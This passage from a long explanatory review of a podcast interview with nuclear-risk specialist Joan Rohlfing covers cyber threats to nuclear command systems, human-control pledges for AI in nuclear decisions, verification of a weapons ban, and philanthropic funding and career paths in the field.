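| False warning during a crisis | A launch in reply to an attack that never happened | The faulty chip of 1980 and Petrov's alarm of 1983 |
| Lost communications | Leaders cannot check a warning, calm a crisis or send orders | A hardware fault that cut contact with 50 missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes in 2010 |
| Compromised components | Leaders lose confidence in their own weapons | Industry warnings about the defence supply chain |
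| Weakened physical security | Theft of a weapon | The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, when a base holding American bombs lost power |

None of these incidents was a cyberattack on nuclear weapons, and no such attack was publicly known in 2018. The incidents show that the systems can fail in ways an attacker might want to reproduce, but not how likely an attacker is to succeed. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer thought a third party was the most plausible source of a false warning, since a state planning a real attack would be more likely to hide its missiles than to invent some. They considered a forged launch order less plausible than the other dangers. An adversary might not need to compromise any components, because a believable lie about having tampered with them could have the same effect.

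Since better security cannot rule out a false warning, the study recommends giving leaders more time to decide, keeping some non-digital equipment, training specialists who understand both computers and nuclear weapons, and starting talks with Russia. States should agree not to attack one another's nuclear systems, though such an agreement would be hard to reach and nearly impossible to verify, because some satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Rohlfing told Wiblin there was consensus that the problem is very significant. That seems fair, but members of the group did not necessarily agree with every recommendation.

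The members disagreed, for instance, about a proposal called "decide under attack". A president who heard of an incoming attack could order retaliation to begin after, say, ten hours, and perhaps only if someone had confirmed the attack. Supporters said this would leave time to cancel a mistaken order while still guaranteeing a response to a real attack. Critics replied that presidents might give such an order too readily, that it might be hard to cancel, and that news of it could provoke the other side to strike. The proposal also relies on communications working throughout the delay, even during a cyberattack, which is doubtful according to the study.

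### Isolation, old equipment and human checks

Wiblin recommended *Hacking the Bomb* (2018), by the British political scientist Andrew Futter, as a sober account of the subject. Futter distinguishes attacks meant to cause a nuclear launch or explosion from those meant to stop a country's weapons from working. States have more reason to try to disable weapons, while terrorists might prefer to set them off. In a crisis, though, an attempt to disable weapons could frighten their owner into using them. Futter had already argued in *Nuclear Weapons in the Cyber Age* (2016) that nuclear weapons were always difficult to manage safely and that cyber threats magnify these problems. This argument fits the normal accident theory that Rohlfing favours.

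The opposing argument is that nuclear systems are unusually hard to attack. Lindsay thinks most nuclear states have some ability to penetrate an adversary's command system, but he stresses that getting in remotely is difficult. HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* reports that officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, told government auditors that current weapons generally contain little vulnerable information technology because they rely on older designs. But the officials added that weapons entering the stockpile after 2030 may contain more.

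Human checks are the strongest part of the case, since officers stopped the alarms of 1979 and 1980 by comparing one source with another. Their value depends on the sources failing independently. In the crisis example above, if both sensors report an attack and their errors are independent, the attack is about 99% likely to be real. If one intruder can make both sensors report an attack, and does so as often as the first sensor gives ordinary false alarms, that probability falls to about 50%. An attacker would try to fool both systems in the same way at the same moment, which an accident is unlikely to do.

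Recent official documents do not show how well the American nuclear command system is protected. By some estimates it comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and the Pentagon is replacing many of them. In January 2026 the DoD Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) opened an audit of how effectively the Pentagon is reducing cyber risks to its high-risk nuclear command systems, but it contains no findings. An earlier review by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that gaps in oversight left the NNSA with little assurance that its subcontractors were protecting sensitive information. This is a weakness in the supply chain, but it does not show that anyone has tampered with a weapon.

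### Artificial intelligence in nuclear systems

In the interview, Rohlfing discussed machine learning mainly as a way to detect secret weapons programmes. She warned about it in the December 2021 forum session, where she summarised a report that Jill Hruby and M. Nina Miller wrote for NTI that August. Hruby and Miller recommended research on fail-safe methods for using AI where mistakes would have severe consequences. They also wanted nuclear states to declare what role humans would keep, or what limits they would place on AI, and to discuss how AI might affect a crisis.

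Several states have since made such declarations. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. Russia joined neither statement. The three-country promise is more useful against blunders because it also covers the information behind the decision. The Biden-Xi statement would still allow a president to rely on a machine's mistaken analysis, as long as a human made the decision. Neither statement includes a way to check compliance.

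AI might also threaten deterrence by helping one country destroy another's weapons before it can retaliate. In a later 80,000 Hours episode, *AGI Won't End Mutually Assured Destruction (Probably)*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment discuss whether AI could find submarines and mobile missiles, make missile defence much more accurate, or disable nuclear command networks. They conclude that AI probably won't end deterrence, partly because an attacker would have to succeed almost everywhere at once. For example, an attacker with an independent 90% chance of destroying each of ten submarines would have only a 35% chance of destroying them all.

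Winter-Levy and Lalwani still think AI could make nuclear war more likely, by encouraging arms races and riskier postures and by shortening the time leaders have to respond. This supports Rohlfing's concern about blunders. A government that fears losing its weapons to a surprise attack may prepare to launch them sooner, whether or not the technology works.

### Could data verify a ban?

In the long term, Rohlfing proposes to prohibit nuclear weapons and use modern technology to catch cheats. She argues that governments already know how to count the weapons deployed on bombers and watch the dismantling of missiles, and that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran tracked uranium from the mine onwards. She thinks they lack the political will to monitor every stage of a weapon's life. She expects machine learning to help because almost everything people do now, including trade, research and the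 production of bomb material, leaves digital traces.

Her evidence is a pilot project that NTI ran with the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), an American nonprofit. C4ADS had large datasets on trade in "dual-use" goods, which can serve either a civilian nuclear programme or a weapons programme. The partners used machine learning to search the records for companies and other organisations that were trading illicitly, and identified a range of them. Rohlfing told Wiblin that the US Commerce Department later put "these entities" on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. In the forum session she said more cautiously that "a number of" them had ended up on government sanctions lists.

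The later listings suggest that the method found some real offenders. But Rohlfing did not say how many organisations it had flagged, how many of those were innocent, or whether the department had acted because of the project. The first two figures matter because offenders are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 companies supply secret weapons programmes, and an algorithm catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 1,089 companies, of which 90, or about 8%, would be guilty. Such a list would be very useful to investigators, but it would not be enough evidence on its own to accuse a state of breaking a treaty.

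Wiblin suggested that poor cybersecurity might have the perverse benefit of letting countries see what their rivals are doing. Rohlfing agreed that hacking was one way to find out, but "maybe not the best way". Such hacking also conflicts with the rule she wants against cyberattacks on nuclear systems, because the victim may not be able to tell monitoring from sabotage.

Monitoring current activity would also reveal little about material that a country made decades ago and hid. In a 1996 history of its plutonium, the US Energy Department reported that its records showed 2.8 tonnes more than it could account for by measurement. Most of the difference was probably measurement error and waste, but 2.8 tonnes would be enough for 350 bombs at the 8 kilograms per bomb that international inspectors assume. It would therefore be hard under a treaty to rule out a hidden stock much larger than the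 handful of bombs Rohlfing considers.

Politics can undo verification even when the techniques work. The United States left the Iran agreement in 2018, and inspections under New START stopped in 2020 and never resumed. Rohlfing is therefore right that political will is a major obstacle, but a ban would depend on it permanently, not just when governments signed.

### The race to rearm

Rohlfing does not think the system has to be perfect. In questions after her London talk, she argued that if a country secretly built "one or two or even five bombs", the world would still be much safer than it is now, because so few weapons are unlikely to disrupt civilisation. This is convincing as a claim about direct damage, since five bombs could destroy several cities but today's arsenals contain thousands.

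The economist Thomas Schelling raised a different problem in "A World Without Nuclear Weapons?" (2009). Disarmed countries would still know how to make nuclear weapons, and he expected them to keep plans to rebuild them quickly. In a serious crisis, each side would fear that the other had started rebuilding, and the first to finish a few bombs could threaten its rival or attack the rival's nuclear plants. Rohlfing's five bombs might be only the start of such a race. Any war between major powers could then become nuclear.

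Her best reply would be that rearming takes weeks or months, whereas a president today may have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond. Governments could use the extra time to discover a mistake, and a country with no finished weapons could not destroy civilisation in the meantime. A ban would therefore greatly reduce the kind of blunder she fears most. But it would create a slower kind, because a monitoring system can also give false alarms, and a mistaken report of secret bomb-making could start the race to rearm that monitoring was meant to prevent.

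The value of the exchange depends on how long rearming would take and how other countries would respond if they caught one cheating. Rohlfing's proposal deals mostly with detection. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear policy specialist who joined her for the question session, broadly agreed but added that much of the solution is not about nuclear weapons, because states also need ways to settle disputes before they become crises.

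## Advice on careers and donations, and the episode's reception

Rohlfing thinks too few people are working on solutions. In her London talk, she called nuclear risk a neglected field, short of money and new ideas, and said young people were leaving because they saw no career ladder. She also showed a graph in which the phrase "nuclear war" appears far less often in print after the Cold War. The graph is weak evidence of neglect because it measures how much people write about nuclear war, not how much useful work they do. Her funding figures are better evidence, though they are inconsistent.

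### How much money was leaving

In the talk, Rohlfing said that philanthropists gave about $85 million a year to groups outside government that work on nuclear risk. The MacArthur Foundation, a large American grantmaker, was leaving the field, and its own analysis found that this would cut the total by 45%. Four months later she told Wiblin that the total had averaged about $60 million a year, of which MacArthur gave $18–20 million. An anonymous donor who had been giving NTI about $15 million a year had also stopped. She put the combined loss at 45–50%, but the two amounts add up to $33–35 million, which is 55–58% of $60 million.

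She may have left the anonymous gifts out of the $60 million. If so, the total was $75 million, and the two donors' departure removed 44–47% of it, close to what she said.

The totals also vary a lot from year to year. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question, quotes grants database figures of $45.9 million in 2016, $83.7 million in 2018 and $33.5 million in 2020. Rohlfing's $85 million is close to the 2018 peak, and her $60 million is close to the 2016–2020 average of $57 million. If MacArthur gave $20 million every year, its share was 24% in 2018 and 60% in 2020, which may be why *Nuclear weapons are an ever present danger*, an opinion article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, puts the share at nearly 60%. Rohlfing was right that the field was losing one of its largest funders, but no single percentage describes the loss well.

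Later estimates of the gap are smaller. Toma (2022) expected it to be about $5 million a year from 2024, after counting new funders and the $30 million that MacArthur was spending on its final grants. Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, told 80,000 Hours in a later interview that total funding had fallen from about $47 million a year to $32 million, a third of what the film *Oppenheimer* cost.

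| Estimate | Yearly total before the loss | Yearly loss | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohlfing's talk | $85 million | $38 million (implied) | 45% |
| Rohlfing's interview | $60 million | $33–35 million | 55–58% (she said 45–50%) |
| Ruhl | $47 million | $15 million | 32% |

Newer figures cover only parts of the field. In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, which describes itself as the largest remaining philanthropic funder of this work, announced a consortium of donors. They pledged $10.2 million over two years, according to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*, or about a quarter of what MacArthur had been giving each year. The first round attracted nearly 500 applications. The members found more than $68 million worth of proposals promising and awarded $5.4 million, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear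 Weapons Policy Fund*, and held a second call in May 2026. If they judged the proposals well, many good projects lack funding.

Whether the field is neglected also depends on whether government spending is counted. Rohlfing estimates that the US government spends about $3 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk, fifty times the philanthropic total she gave Wiblin. In her view, MacArthur's exit still matters because the government money goes on things like securing nuclear material, and almost none of it on finding a better system than deterrence. She added that philanthropists spend $5–9 billion a year on climate change. Outside groups can't easily replace donations with government funding. Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming relevance* reports that many have tried, but that public funds have shrunk too.

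### Why MacArthur left

About six years before the interview, MacArthur replaced its broad nuclear grants with a "big bet" on the single goal of ending the production of material for nuclear weapons worldwide. Rohlfing told Wiblin that Trump's election in 2016 ended the political opportunity for this. A new foundation president later reviewed the strategy and concluded that the bet would fail. Rohlfing agreed, but asked why MacArthur did not choose a different nuclear goal. She thinks it was because the foundation's senior nuclear officer had left and nobody on the board or in the leadership knew enough about the subject to argue for it. In her forum session, she said the money went to climate and social justice instead.

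MacArthur's own account makes the exit look less accidental. In Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, a foundation official describes all the foundation's big bets as time-limited and due to end in the coming years. That explains why this programme stopped, though not why MacArthur started no other nuclear work. Carl Robichaud, who had run nuclear grantmaking at Carnegie, said in London that outside evaluators had found significant impact but no clear path to the goal, though he did not see the exit as a verdict on the grants. Rohlfing also blamed her profession for describing the problem in language that few outsiders understand.

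### Getting into the field

Rohlfing advises newcomers to learn the subject, through a degree or on the job, and to look for internships. She considers a doctorate "nice, but not necessary", because most people who manage nuclear weapons trained in government or the military. People who prefer another career can help by donating part of a high income, which effective altruists call earning to give.

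Rohlfing earned a master's degree in public management, did internships, and entered the Pentagon through the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which recruited from graduate schools. The Pentagon's civilian side took three fellows a year and trained them for two years. She also spent time in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's nuclear division, which worked on targeting and doctrine. She said that much of this entry route had disappeared by 2022.

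The programme no longer exists. President Trump ordered its end in February 2025, and the Office of Personnel Management's *Sunset of the Pathways Presidential Management Fellows Program* (2025) removed its regulations that August. About 330 fellows a year would otherwise have completed it. The office argued that agencies could recruit the same people in other ways and that the government would save at least $3.7 million a year. *PMF Bill One Pager* (2025), which Senator Kim's office wrote to promote a bill on the programme, counters that many fellows go on to become high-ranking officials. The saving is small compared with the cost of the nuclear arsenal, but few fellows ever worked on nuclear policy.

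Two related federal programs still exist, one for student interns and one for recent graduates, so Rohlfing's advice to start with an internship is still usable. The government has also started trying to recruit young people again. Newhouse (2026), in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing*, reported a goal for at least 33% of outside hires to be early in their careers. *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that by November officials were urging students to apply despite the administration's cuts to the workforce. These efforts cover the whole government, and may not mean that nuclear policy offices are hiring.

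Jobs outside government are scarce too. In 2022 NTI had about 60 staff and took 25 to 30 interns a year. It also lent staff to the Pentagon and the Energy Department for two or three years at a time, which let some of them work in government without waiting for a vacancy.

80,000 Hours later published its own advice on nuclear careers, with Rohlfing as one of its examples. Like her, it favours government work, especially in Congress, where very few staff specialise in nuclear weapons. It is more hopeful than she was about jobs at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which it thinks sometimes struggles to hire. But it discourages most people from joining the armed forces, where a nuclear specialist may spend 10 to 20 years operating weapons before having any say in policy.

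One reader found Rohlfing's story helpful but warned newcomers not to commit to particular policies too early. 80,000 Hours had named a proposed American sea-launched nuclear cruise missile as a weapon worth stopping, partly because an adversary could not tell whether an approaching missile was nuclear. The reader replied that some specialists think the missile would prevent war by deterring Russia from using its own low-yield weapons. The reader's warning is also good advice for Rohlfing's listeners, because well-informed people in the profession reject several of her remedies.

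### What donors should pay for

Wiblin asked what NTI would do with another $20 million a year. Rohlfing said she would divide it roughly evenly between reducing near-term risk, designing a safer long-term system (her proposed verified ban on nuclear weapons), raising public awareness, training a new generation and working with particular regions. She declined to rank them because she thinks they all have to happen at once. For example, members of Congress had told her they supported the near-term measures but never heard from voters about them.

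An even split across the five areas is a poor choice for a donor who wants to do the most good with the next dollar, since that dollar is unlikely to be equally useful in each. The case for funding is strongest for people and ideas. Robichaud argued that donors should pay for both before governments are ready to use them, and Rohlfing offers a precedent. Harvard research that Carnegie funded at the end of the Cold War helped create Cooperative Threat Reduction, an American programme that by her count led to the dismantling of more than 13,000 warheads. She worked on the legislation as a congressional aide. One success chosen with hindsight is weak evidence about the average grant, but a donor could accept many failures for a small chance of another success on that scale.

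Robichaud now directs the nuclear programme at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and follows this approach. Longview funds research, unofficial talks between rival powers and the training of future officials, all aimed at a small circle of decision-makers. Rohlfing also wants to reach the public, because she thinks persuading officials alone has not worked.

For a listener with more than $100,000 to give, Rohlfing named about a dozen organisations. They included the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies for training, the Arms Control Association for advocacy and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* for public education. She also praised Horizon 2045, a project on a future without nuclear weapons. NTI helps to run it, although Wiblin had asked for suggestions other than NTI. She gave no evidence of how much each organisation achieves per dollar, but most spend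 $2 million a year or less on nuclear work, so $100,000 would be at least 5% of a typical budget.

### Preventing a war or surviving one

Another listener asked how much effort should go into surviving a nuclear war instead of preventing one. Wiblin mentioned ALLFED, a group that looks for ways to feed people through a nuclear winter, when soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Rohlfing gave prevention much more weight. She said resilience would be unnecessary if prevention succeeded, and that real resilience would mean redesigning power, banking, trade and food production.

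This sets too high a standard for resilience, because a plan to feed people could save many lives even if the banks failed. Her own forecast of a one-in-three chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2100 also weakens the argument, because it implies a good chance that preparations will be needed.

Rohlfing wants donors to fund research into what would happen after a nuclear war. She said researchers understand blast and radiation fairly well and have done good work on nuclear winter, but NTI had found almost nothing on how the loss of one essential system would bring down others. A city that loses power may also lose its water supply, and it may run out of food if trade stops. People looking for food may stop going to work, including those who would repair the power grid. She argued that nobody can know where resilience is most needed until somebody studies these cascading failures.

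Ruhl thinks donors should pay more attention to a third possibility, stopping a nuclear war after it has begun. He compares this to wearing a seat belt, which people do even though they also try not to crash. He argues that the largest wars would do most of the damage and that few donors fund work on keeping a small war from growing. One of his examples is the crisis hotline between Washington and Beijing. When an American spy plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan in 2001, Chinese leaders did not respond to repeated American attempts to reach them. Ruhl would fund unofficial talks about using hotlines and research into China's attitude to them.

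Ruhl's proposal fits Rohlfing's fear of blunders well, since a hotline could help leaders explain an accidental explosion before anyone retaliates. She also wants to reduce the consequences if deterrence fails, so they differ mainly in emphasis. The main danger is that leaders who believe they can limit a nuclear war may be more willing to risk one. Ruhl says he does not mean to encourage nuclear war-fighting, but he would not control how governments use the research.

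A reader of the 80,000 Hours post about Ruhl's interview doubted that donors should concentrate on the largest wars. In past wars, the probability density of a death toll *d* has been roughly proportional to *d*^−2.6. Multiplying by *d* gives expected deaths proportional to *d*^−1.6, so the reader concluded that wars 1,000 times as deadly should get only 0.0016% as much spending. But this compares single death tolls, and a donor would have to compare ranges. The range from 1 million to 2 million deaths is 1,000 times as wide as the range from 1,000 to 2,000, which raises the figure to 1.6%. The reader also acknowledged that nuclear wars may escalate faster than the conventional wars the formula is based on. The objection suggests that very large wars may be rare, but it does not show that Ruhl's priorities are wrong.

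### Extinction or lasting collapse

Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risks, has estimated the chance that nuclear war causes human extinction at 5.93 × 10^−12 a year, or about one in 170 billion. He notes that even a very severe nuclear winter would involve only about 1% of one study's estimate of the soot from the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Extinction may well be very unlikely, but nobody can know the risk that precisely. If there were even a one-in-a-million chance that the true figure was one in 100,000 a year, that possibility would add 10^−11 to the annual risk, which is more than Grilo's whole estimate.

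His number is compatible with Rohlfing's half a percent, because hers also covers catastrophes that people survive. She worries that a large war could undo the gains in health, income and freedom since the Industrial Revolution, and that humanity might recover slowly or never. She told Wiblin that effective altruists were "overly focused on nuclear winter" as the only route to extinction. A regional war could also be terrible without threatening the species. She cited a study in which 100 weapons used between India and Pakistan put more than 2 billion people at risk of famine.

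People who care mainly about humanity's long-term future need to know how likely civilisation is to recover from a collapse. The philosopher Toby Ord has said that in his book *The Precipice* he treated collapse as about ten times as likely as direct extinction, with a 90% chance of recovery. The remaining 10% chance of permanent loss made collapse as great a danger as direct extinction, so including it roughly doubled his estimates. Rohlfing gave no probability of recovery. But a collapse that lasted a century would be a disaster for everyone who lived through it, and would be worth preventing even if their descendants eventually rebuilt.

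### How the audience responded

Effective altruists' response to Rohlfing is easier to document than their response to this episode. In her forum session, two months before the recording, one reader thanked her for putting a number on the risk, and another asked whether they could petition MacArthur to change its mind. Rohlfing wrote that her own colleagues had begun to feel like a "dying tribe" and that effective altruists brought new energy. 80,000 Hours went on to use her career as an example, which suggests that it still respected her, but not that the interview changed anyone's plans or donations.

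Another specialist, the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis, was less impressed by effective altruists. He said on a podcast that their work on nuclear risk was as misguided as the early ideas of Strategic Air Command. He was not talking about Rohlfing. He thought that deterrence takes so long to explain to outsiders that his field struggles to raise money. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that Lewis had named no specific errors and that specialists do not seem to forecast much better than other people. Lewis replied that he was glad the community existed, and said that experts like him had served it poorly by not providing better data.

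In the exchange, Lewis wanted outsiders to understand how deterrence works before judging it, while the forum's readers wanted claims they could check and estimates they could compare. Rohlfing got on well with the readers partly because she was willing to give a numerical estimate. She and Lewis also agreed that people in their profession explain their work badly.

Wiblin closed the episode by mentioning three possible funders. The economist Tyler Cowen had expressed interest in funding creative nuclear projects through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures, but Wiblin reported no specific commitment. The FTX Future Fund had just launched, but shut down in November 2022 when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, collapsed. Longview had announced its nuclear programme before the episode came out and was looking for someone to lead it with Robichaud. The programme still makes grants,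 and its priorities now include the effect of artificial intelligence on nuclear stability.
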